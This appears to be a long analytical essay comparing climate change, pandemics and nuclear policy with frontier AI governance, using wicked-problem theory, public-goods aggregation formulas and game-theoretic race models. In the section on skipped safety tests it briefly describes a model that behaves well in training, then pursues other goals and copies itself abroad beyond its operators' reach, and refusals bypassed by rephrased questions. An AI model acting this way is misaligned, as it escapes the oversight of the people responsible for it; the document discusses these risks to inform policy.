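# Climate change and other planetary problems as models for international cooperation on advanced AI

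## The comparison and the idea of a wicked problem

People compare climate change with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because in both cases each actor gains from its own conduct while everyone shares the harm. A country that burns coal keeps the electricity, but the warming affects the whole planet. A company that builds a more powerful AI system keeps the revenue, and its home country gains economic and military strength, but the risk of misuse, accident or loss of human control extends to people who had no say. No government can remove either danger by restraining only itself. People who accept the comparison look to environmental diplomacy for ideas about governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. They draw on the world climate conferences held since 1979, the treaties against ozone loss and the record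 of pandemics.

Some of the best-known advocates are former officials. The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen founded by Nelson Mandela, called for an international AI safety body in May 2023. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who has chaired the group, later repeated the call in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. In February 2024 the group joined the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, in an *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*. The letter groups the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI, and The Elders' reason for the grouping was that these risks "cannot be tackled by any country acting alone". Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argued that governments have managed global risks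 before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so again. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality together as existential threats that September, as Rafizadeh reported in *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’*.

These statements don't establish much. They group AI with climate change because both cross borders, but so do a great many other problems. Those who group the two also see differences between them. A commission of health experts convened by *The Lancet* counted 17 global threats in October 2026 and held that governments acting only for their own populations cannot solve the problems posed by AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. But it said that only nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI could cause human extinction this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI,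 Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

Writers disagree about what the climate record teaches. Simon Chesterman, an international lawyer writing in Just Security, treats it as a warning. He blames the weakness of AI governance on the shift of power to private companies, states' fear of driving innovation abroad, and the failure of global processes to manage collective action problems, "epitomized by the climate crisis". *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, by Steve Newman on the blog Second Thoughts, reads the same history as slow success. Solar panels cost about 400 times more in 1975 than in 2023, and patient work by scientists, campaigners and officials helped to make clean energy cheap enough for governments to demand it. Facts support both readings, so the history alone will not settle what AI policy should borrow from it.

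### Wicked and super wicked problems

Academic versions of the comparison often use the term "wicked problem", which comes from city planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail, because science had developed to deal with "tame" problems. A tame problem, such as an equation, has a clear statement and an answer that anyone can check, while a wicked problem, which need not be evil, has neither. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, four of which are enough to show how the idea works.

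A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and each way of describing it suggests a different remedy. People who see climate change as a problem with energy technology will fund batteries and reactors, while those who see it as an injustice done by rich countries to poor ones will ask for compensation. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, finds a similar split over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual task. Those who treat AGI as an engineering problem look to advances in computing, and those who treat it as an ethical one look for ways to align its behaviour with human values.

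It also has no stopping rule, meaning that nothing marks the point at which the work is done. Each tenth of a degree of warming does more damage, so Newman sees a target of 1.5°C or 2°C more as a rallying cry than as a physical threshold. Most harms from AI, such as spam, job loss and automated crime, also grow with each gain in capability. Newman allows one large exception, the level of capability at which AI could escape human control, but nobody knows where that level is.

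Every attempt at a solution is a "one-shot operation", because nobody can undo its consequences and try again. A coal plant approved today may run for forty years. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot retrieve the copies.

Finally, a wicked problem can be a symptom of another one. Emissions, for example, come from economies built on fossil fuels. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* (2026) traces many of AI's harms to decades of economic policy that favoured capital over labour before the technology arrived, and warns that focusing on fixing the models leaves the underlying economic structures unchanged.

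Another of Rittel and Webber's ten properties is that every wicked problem is essentially unique. If they were right, showing that climate change and AI are both wicked problems gives a reason to doubt that what worked for one will work for the other.

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, accepted that "wicked" arguably describes most policy problems. They singled out climate change by four further features, and named problems that have all four "super wicked":

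- Time is running out. Most political causes can lose and return, as universal health care did in the United States after its defeat in 1993. The atmosphere grants no second attempt, and no compromise between parties changes how it responds.
- Those who want to end the problem also cause it. Homes produced roughly 17% of US carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles 20%, and climate campaigners live in homes and drive cars too.
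- No central authority controls enough of the relevant choices. States answer to no world government, and the decisions that matter lie scattered across industries and levels of government.
- People discount the future irrationally. Levin and colleagues compare the public to smokers who know the danger and light the next cigarette anyway.

Their remedy also draws on the comparison with a smoker. A reformed smoker can pay a friend on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday, when the craving will be strong. Governments, they argue, should likewise adopt policies that are hard to reverse and that win more supporters as they spread, even if they begin small. They distrust "big bang" laws that require everyone to change their behaviour at once, since such laws either fail to pass or provoke a backlash.

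*Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (Gruetzemacher, 2018) applies the four features to AI. The paper puts the safe development of AGI at the top of a hierarchy. Job automation and military AI are beneath it and are also super wicked problems, while everyday matters such as the accountability of algorithms are lower down and count only as wicked. The upper problems affect one another. For instance, mass unemployment might bring populists to power who then abandon agreements on AI safety.

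Advanced AI seems to fit these features. The case for urgency has become stronger since 2018, when Gruetzemacher cited a majority of experts who expected AGI within a century. Seven years later, Doker cites the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that it could emerge during 2026. There is still no central authority. The UN Security Council met on the existential risks of AI in September 2026, but according to the IPS Journal article, written the following month, it was still unclear who is in charge if something goes wrong. The technology executives at that meeting are a clear example of people causing the problem they wish to end, since the same article notes that they were calling for a pause while rushing to build more powerful systems.

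Irrational discounting fits AI less well. Gruetzemacher expects people to refuse any delay because the systems that precede AGI will improve their lives so much. But the smoker in the analogy accepts the medical evidence and smokes anyway. A person who wants better medicines from AI soon and doubts the forecasts of catastrophe may be wrong about the risk without discounting the future irrationally. Committing to future choices in advance does little for someone who never agreed that there was a danger.

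Gruetzemacher also argued that all stakeholders benefit from cooperation on climate change, but not all benefit from cooperation on AI. This may be the most important difference between the two cases. Both claims are disputable, since a country that depends on oil exports can lose from a climate treaty, and every AI developer would gain from avoiding a catastrophe that killed its own staff. Still, the difference concerns incentives, which the word "wicked" does not describe.

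Doker assessed AGI against all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties and concluded that regulators need adaptive, iterative rules, which they should develop during the transition from today's narrower systems to general ones. Doker also writes that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, which overlooks Gruetzemacher. The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the theory, because if every solution is a one-shot operation that allows no learning by trial and error, regulators cannot count on improving the rules through iteration.

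### Does the label explain anything?

A more general criticism of the concept is that its criteria are too vague. Newman and Head, in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, studied the debates over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, and concluded that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes. The vagueness of the criteria explains both results. As the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos point out in *The wicked, wicked problems*, every social problem meets the criteria on a generous reading and almost none does on a strict one. They call "wicked" a dramatic label, with no clear conditions for its use and no clear consequences for policy. They add that Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with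 a caricature of science and ignored what social scientists can find out, for example through the field experiments on poverty that won Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee a share of the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the notion outright.

The objection is sound against the label but weaker against the separate attributes, which Peters and Tarpey still consider useful for understanding a problem and designing a response. The questions of whether a mistake can be reversed and whether any authority can enforce a rule have answers, and those answers can differ between climate and AI. The super wicked features withstand the objection better than the original ten because each is a claim that could turn out to be false.

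### The basic terms of collective action

Economists and political scientists have more exact terms for the main similarity between advanced AI and planetary problems such as climate change. These terms can be explained with the example of a street of houses heated by wood stoves.

An *externality* is a good or bad effect of someone's action on other people, such as smoke drifting from one family's chimney into the neighbours' bedrooms. A *public good* benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it, like clean air in the street. A *global public good*, such as a stable climate, benefits every country in this way. *Free riding* means benefiting from other people's restraint without restraining oneself, as a family does if it keeps burning wood after the rest of the street has paid for cleaner heating.

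In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. For example, two neighbours might each heat their home with a smoky stove that does £200 of harm each winter to each of the two homes. Clean heating would cost each household £300 more per winter. A household that switches pays £300 and spares itself £200 of harm, so it loses £100 whether or not the other switches. If both switch, each pays £300 and avoids £400 of harm, so each is £100 better off than if neither had switched. But if each household follows its own interest, both keep their stoves.

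In the type of *coordination game* called an assurance game or stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Suppose the prices stay the same, but any smoke ruins the washing on the line, so that one stove does the full £400 of damage to each home and a second adds nothing. A household now gains £100 by switching if its neighbour switches, and wastes £300 if the neighbour does not. Clean air and smoke are both stable outcomes, and which one results depends on what each household expects the other to do.

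The two games need different remedies, so a treaty designed for one may fail in the other. In the coordination game, a credible promise can be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a household that trusts its neighbour to switch still saves money by burning wood, so it will switch only if a fine, a subsidy or something else changes the payoffs.

### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from one problem applies to another only if the conditions that produced it are present in both, so a general resemblance between the problems is little reason to transfer it. Testing whether a lesson applies to AI requires identifying what made the original policy work or fail, then checking whether those conditions exist in AI.

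Newman's reading of climate history illustrates this test. On that reading, the encouraging part of the history depends on clean technology having become cheaper than dirty technology, which won over buyers who didn't care about the climate. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever have such an advantage over unsafe AI. Warming can also be measured objectively, whereas AI capabilities, and especially AI risks, cannot. The advice to wait for better technology to make regulation painless therefore doesn't carry over to AI unless someone can show what would give safe AI a comparable advantage. The same test applies to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

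Nuclear weapons, the older and more popular analogy for AI, show what happens when people skip that step. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can do that because uranium and plutonium are physical, whereas AI software is hard to detect and changes quickly. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Governments also founded the IAEA when Hiroshima was a recent memory, and no comparable event has produced agreement about the dangers of AI. Chesterman, who proposed an AI counterpart to the agency in 2021, concedes much of this and calls the lack of such visceral evidence perhaps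 the greatest flaw in the analogy.

A narrower comparison with nuclear policy works better. Some of the works in Hatz's review borrow only the idea of controlling a scarce physical input and apply it to the advanced chips that AI training requires. The comparison partly holds because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. However, chips give off no detectable radiation, and once a model exists, its weights can spread without any chips changing hands.

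Hatz thinks critics make too much of such differences, because analogies between quite dissimilar cases can still supply concepts, widen the range of proposals that people take seriously, and warn against old mistakes. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed to lock in American dominance. A negotiator on AI can learn from that without believing that software resembles uranium. This is a fair point, and it limits the test to claims that a policy that worked before will work again. But even a warning applies only if the cases share some condition, which here is a rival that expects to lose from the deal.

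The test is also limited because history happened only once, as several scholars in Hatz's review acknowledge about the nuclear record. Nobody can rerun the 1940s without Hiroshima, or the ozone negotiations with different chemicals, to find out which conditions caused the outcomes.

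## How one actor's choice becomes a loss for everyone

With both climate change and AI, we can trace the harm from a single decision to people on the other side of the world.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a warmer planet

A coal-fired power station emits roughly one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity it sells, and its owner keeps the revenue. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, after which it no longer matters where it was emitted. It absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space, and the warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps still more heat. Pérez-Ortiz (2026) notes in *Position* that feedbacks of this kind roughly double or triple the warming.

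The effect also lasts. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) cites calculations that if all emissions stopped at once, about 70% of the excess carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century later, and about 40% after a thousand years.

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a power station warms the planet by less than a trillionth of a degree, but the warming affects everybody. Suppose it eventually causes $100 of damage worldwide, $1 of it in the power station's own country. A government that cares only about its own citizens will pay up to $1 to prevent that tonne, although the world would gain from preventing it at any cost below $100. The owner bears almost none of that $1, so they will pay nothing. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* points out that the incentive would be different if each country's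 climate depended only on its own emissions.

### From a skipped safety test to people in other countries

An AI developer might finish a new model just as a rival is about to release a similar one. Fully testing whether the model can help design a pathogen, break into computer networks or evade its operators would take six more weeks. By skipping the test, the developer gains six weeks of revenue and the market share that the rival would have taken. If its home government uses the model, the state may gain a military lead too. Some countries already treat AI as a key resource for strategic competition and put their own security above global common goods, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

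The harm can reach other countries by several routes. The first is misuse. Perhaps the test would have shown that a few rephrased questions get past the model's refusals. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a single motivated person with AI assistance could do what once required a team of experts. If that person released a disease in one city, airline passengers could carry it abroad. The second route is a cyberattack, in which the model finds a flaw in software that hospitals and banks use in many countries, and criminals exploit it before anyone can repair it. The third is loss of control. A model that behaved well in training might pursue different goals once in use and copy itself to rented computers abroad, where neither the developer nor its government can switch it off. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, gives as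 a reason for international rules that such harms cannot be contained within one jurisdiction.

These chains are much less certain than the one from coal to warming. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little heat, but most skipped tests would harm nobody, because the model would be safe anyway or another precaution would catch the fault. A developer who skips a test therefore imposes on other people a small chance of a very large loss.

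For example, skipping a test might save a developer six weeks, worth $50 million, but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, twenty times the gain. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $20 billion and the disaster would wipe it out, its own expected loss is only $20 million, which is less than the $50 million gain, so skipping the test pays. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that would kill the developer's staff. They have good reason to fear it, but their own lives are a tiny part of what they put at risk.

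*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a familiar market failure. A company pays for safety measures out of its own profits but cannot capture most of the benefit, so it invests too little in them, and each company or country is tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts.

### How separate actions combine

The effect of one actor's restraint depends on how it combines with everyone else's. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up, until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other ways they can combine. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n actors, and X is the amount of the public good they all receive.

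Cuts in emissions do add up:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in Chile does as much good as cutting a tonne in Japan, and the same is true of the chemicals that destroy ozone. Each country benefits as much from other countries' cuts as from its own, so it has a reason to leave the work to them. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* includes a simple model in which the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride.

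Smallpox eradication follows the minimum, or weakest link:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

While a virus circulates in one country, it can return to all the others, so eradication depends on the least successful country. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease might have survived. Countries have a better incentive to eliminate a disease than to cut emissions, because the last country to eliminate it completes eradication and never has to vaccinate against it again.

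Even so, the campaign to eradicate smallpox came close to failing. The economist Scott Barrett gives the figures in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). International assistance of about $98 million helped produce benefits worth $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1. The United States alone gained $150 million a year. Yet voluntary contributions were small, and the poor countries where smallpox persisted paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders.

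Asteroid defence follows the maximum, or best effort:

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

One successful mission saves everyone, and a second adds nothing. According to the Resources essay, the mission would be funded because paying for all of it would be in a single country's interest. Knowledge often works the same way. An American charity funded the research behind both main polio vaccines, which doctors then used around the world.

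Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison later tested these rules in the laboratory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) found that, as theory predicts, people free-rode least under the minimum rule, where anyone who holds back also reduces their own reward, and most under the maximum rule.

Solar geoengineering raises a different difficulty, because one country could impose it on all the others. The idea is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had a similar effect and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Weitzman cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which even a medium-sized economy could afford. He calls this a "free driver" problem, in which one actor supplies too much of something that others may fear, rather than too little of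 something that everyone wants, as a free rider does.

If gᵢ is the amount of cooling that country i prefers, and no country can remove the particles that another has added, the outcome is:

G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

With solar geoengineering, the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for the rest. The largest single effort also determines the outcome in asteroid defence, but everyone wants the asteroid to miss, whereas countries disagree about how much cooling is good. Weitzman proposes requiring a supermajority vote to increase the cooling. He suspects that countries would agree to this more easily than to emission cuts, because there is no large bill to divide.

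Many problems follow more than one rule. Barrett classes antibiotic resistance as a weakest-link problem, because resistant bacteria that evolve in a country with careless prescribing can spread to any other. But resistance also grows with the sum of all antibiotic use, since each dose favours the bacteria that survive it. Discovering a new antibiotic depends on the single best effort.

In pandemic prevention, too, one laboratory can invent a vaccine for the whole world, but detecting outbreaks depends on the weakest link. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in China, Chinese authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Barrett explains that the authorities had no legal obligation to report it because the international rules at the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

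Barrett also counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem. No country can rely on the others to stop an attack, so he expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

### Where an AI catastrophe fits

A global AI catastrophe is closer to the weakest link than to the sum. If any one developer could cause it, the world is safe only when every developer avoids it. Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe over some period, so that 1 − pᵢ is the probability that it does not. If the risks are independent, the probability that nobody causes one is the product of all these terms, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

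P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If five developers each carry an invented risk of 2%, the total risk is P = 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If four of them then cut their risk tenfold, to 0.2%, but the fifth abandons its precautions and its risk rises to 10%, the total rises slightly, to 1 − (0.998⁴ × 0.90), or 10.7%.

A country that produces 2% of global emissions cannot cancel out deep cuts by every other country. If it increased its emissions fivefold while all the others cut theirs by 90%, the world total would still fall by about 80%.

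The formula explains less of this contrast than it seems to. Adding small probabilities gives almost the right total (10% for five risks of 2%, when the true figure is 9.6%), so five equal emitters who changed their emissions in the same proportions as the developers would also end slightly above where they began. AI differs because few developers work at the frontier and one of them can multiply its risk just by skipping its tests. A country would need years to build enough power stations to multiply its emissions as much. Also, if most countries cut emissions, the world is still cooler than it would have been, whereas four careful developers cannot undo a catastrophe that the fifth has caused.

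The assumption of independence is doubtful because developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may be in all of them. Pérez-Ortiz lists reliance on the same models and datasets as one way a local failure can cascade. The table compares independent risks with the two extremes.

| Risks of the five developers | Failures coincide as far as possible | Independent | Failures never coincide |
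|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Four at 0.2%, one at 10% | 10% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| All at 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When one developer is reckless, it accounts for nearly all the danger, whether or not developers' failures tend to coincide. This is the weakest-link pattern. When all developers are equally careful, the overall risk depends heavily on whether their failures coincide. For the same individual risks, coinciding failures make a catastrophe less likely, but it might be worse because no developer would have a sound system to respond with. The individual risks may also rise together, because one company's haste puts pressure on its rivals.

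AI lacks the main advantage of a weakest-link problem, which is that other people's success makes one's own effort more worthwhile. If a developer lowers its risk by one percentage point, the total risk falls by 0.92 points when the other four developers each have a 2% risk, and by 0.99 points when they each have a 0.2% risk. So a developer has hardly any extra reason to reduce its risk when its rivals reduce theirs. One country's failure could have undone smallpox eradication, but the last country with the disease had a strong incentive to finish the job. AI safety seems to share much of that fragility while giving developers little such incentive.

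Each additional developer adds to the danger. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 18.3%. Varian finds a similar pattern when participants' costs differ. As the number of participants grows, weakest-link systems become less reliable, while systems that depend on the sum of efforts become more reliable.

Varian also compares legal remedies. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure pays for it, however careful they were. In a weakest-link system this does not generally produce enough care, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to make an effort. A negligence rule, under which only those who fall below a set standard pay, can produce the right amount. Applied to AI, this favours a minimum standard for every developer over compensation afterwards, which in any case no court could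 collect after a global catastrophe.

Safety research is partly a best-effort good, because everyone could benefit if one team invented a way to detect deceptive models. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures also advance capabilities, so countries may keep them private to preserve a technological lead. And a published method protects the world only if even the most careless developer uses it.

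### Does everyone really bear the loss?

The formulas describe whether harm occurs, but not who suffers it. Climate change harms some countries more than others. Rising seas could flood much of Bangladesh and changes in the monsoon could damage Indian farming, while a cold inland country might gain some farmland from modest warming. Barrett notes that ozone depletion threatened rich countries most, because it was greater near the poles and people with white skin were most vulnerable. Countries still cooperated, because those with the most to lose compensated others for joining. Unequal harm is a greater obstacle to cooperation when those who cause the harm are less exposed to it than others.

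Many of AI's present harms also fall on particular groups. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and their examples of local harm include biased hiring and lending, crashes of autonomous cars and leaks of personal data. A national regulator can protect many of the victims without waiting for a treaty. Grey and Segerie call harm "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and "existential" if humanity could never recover from it. The comparison with climate change is strongest for these larger harms, but no AI system has yet caused one, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for warming.

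Local action can still help against global risks. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food developed within countries or regions before they became international. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, led to improvements in the United States that later contributed to international standards. They suggest that AI rules could develop the same way. This precedent is less reassuring if the first serious AI accident is global.

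A deeper objection is that a model's capabilities alone don't determine whether it causes a disaster. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, overlook the organisations, rules and habits that stand between a capability and its effects. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Two of the three had set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

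The harm from a skipped test may depend partly on how well prepared the affected countries are. A country that repairs its software quickly and prepares its hospitals would suffer less from the same attack than one that does neither. Much of this protection would benefit the country that pays for it, as a sea wall does, so free riding would be less of a problem. Governments could then make themselves considerably safer without any agreement on AI development.

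The argument works better for some dangers than for others. Slow-moving organisations delay the adoption of AI in medicine or law, but a criminal can use AI against a victim who has not adopted it. Attackers face other obstacles, such as the laboratory work needed to turn a design into a pathogen, though a cyberattack involves fewer. Resilience might also do little against a system that has escaped human control and can adapt to each defence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, was less confident about the time available. It warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and that governments may lose the chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. Neither side has direct evidence, because such a catastrophe has never happened.

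### If the catastrophe is unlikely or escapable

The analogy weakens if catastrophe is unlikely enough. In the example of the skipped test, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster made the test worth far more to the world than the six weeks it would take. If skipping it added only a one-in-a-million chance, the expected loss would be $1 million against a gain of $50 million. The world would then do better without the test, and a treaty would have no conflict between private and common interest to resolve. Delay would also deprive other people of any benefits the model brings, such as new medicines. But a low probability is decisive only if the loss is limited, so someone who values human survival at far more than $1 trillion could still want the test at one in a million.

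If countries can escape the catastrophe, how well the climate analogy holds depends on how they do so. If each can protect itself at a reasonable cost, AI safety becomes mainly a matter for national governments, with international help for countries too poor to pay for protection. If only the leading developer's country can escape, perhaps because its own systems protect it, the harm still crosses borders, but the country best able to prevent it has less reason to do so. The problem is then more like pollution that drifts downwind than like global warming, and the other countries would have to offer the leading developer's country something in return for restraint.

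*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that a few high-profile incidents anywhere in the world can create enough unease to prevent everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. This can happen even if the direct damage from every incident stays local. A careless company can therefore drive away its careful rivals' customers, which gives those rivals a commercial reason to share safety information with it.

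## Why states and companies keep racing

Most governments say they want to limit global warming, and the heads of several leading AI companies say that AI could be catastrophic, yet both groups continue the activities that create these risks. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain this without assuming that anyone is stupid or dishonest.

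### Emissions as a many-country dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma of the two neighbours with smoky stoves can also arise among a hundred players. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, shared equally among 100 identical countries, and each country can avoid emitting one tonne for $30. A country that makes the cut pays $30 to spare itself $1 of damage, so refusing is the *dominant* strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the others do. Yet if all 100 cut, each pays $30 and avoids $100 of damage, leaving it $70 better off than if none had.

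*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) describes climate change in these terms. A treaty can change the payoffs, but how many countries it can keep as members is a separate problem.

### The prize for being first

In this game restraint costs money and little else. A country that spends $29 more than it saves is poorer, but its neighbours' gain doesn't harm it. A state or company that holds back on AI may also fall behind its rivals in competing for a prize that only one of them can win. Climate policy has a weak version of this problem, since a steelmaker that pays for its emissions can lose orders to a foreign rival that does not, but losing those orders doesn't leave its country at the mercy of the rival's.

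Companies are competing for commercial gain. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, argued in a 2026 editorial that firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI cannot slow down alone without falling behind rivals, and that their planned stock-market listings add to the pressure. States are seeking military and political advantage. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump's declaration that "America is going to win it". The essay criticises the view that the first country to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, would dominate the world.

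In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to separate the incentive to win the prize from the ordinary externality that AI shares with emissions. Gan modeled three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each company may devote to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

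Two forces produce the gap in risk. Like a polluter, each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates (the externality), and each gains from arriving before the others (the contest). When Gan removes the contest first, over 90% of the gap closes. The contest explains less of the gap when the externality is removed first, and 65% on average across the two orders. That average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

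These figures illustrate a scenario and do not measure real rivalry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose the strength of the contest that would make companies put half their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other forces don't explain. The calculation does show that if companies are racing that fast despite that much danger, the externality alone is too weak to explain it.

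In Gan's model, too, restraint by one company achieves little, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because going faster still benefits each company as much as before. Even a rule that made every company use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Publishing every advance immediately would work better in the model, because no company could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and publishing would also inform foreign rivals.

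### A two-state example

The following example shows how the prize and the danger interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

Two states can each race to ASI or pause. The prize for winning is worth 1. Each state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other, and a catastrophe wipes out the prize and leaves both states with a loss of C. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If one races alone and there is no catastrophe, it takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

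Suppose the rival pauses. Racing pays 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing pays 0.5, so racing is better if:

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, or C < 2.33

Now suppose the rival races. Pausing pays −0.15C, because the rival may still cause a catastrophe. If both race, the chance that neither causes one is 0.85², or 72.25%, so racing pays half of 0.7225, minus 0.2775C. It is better if:

0.36125 − 0.2775C > −0.15C, or C < 2.83

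The table gives one state's payoff for a value of C in each range.

| | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

When C is below about 2.33, each state does best by racing whatever the other does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 2.33 and 2.83, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. At C = 2.5, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause. Above about 2.83, each state does best by pausing, even if it knows its rival will race.

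Trust matters only in a narrow range of C because each racer adds its own risk. Many models instead assume that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Under that assumption, a state that joins a race already under way adds no danger, so racing remains the best reply to a racing rival however large C is, and trust matters at every value of C above 2.33.

### An early model of the race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster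 at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives:

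s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the precautions, unless teams had reason to be completely safe to begin with.

If every team knows the others' abilities, the most able team wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so a closer race is more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas with enmity set to 1. At µ = 1, a team that abandons all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in ability, while at µ = 2 it can make up for only half of that gap.

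| | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
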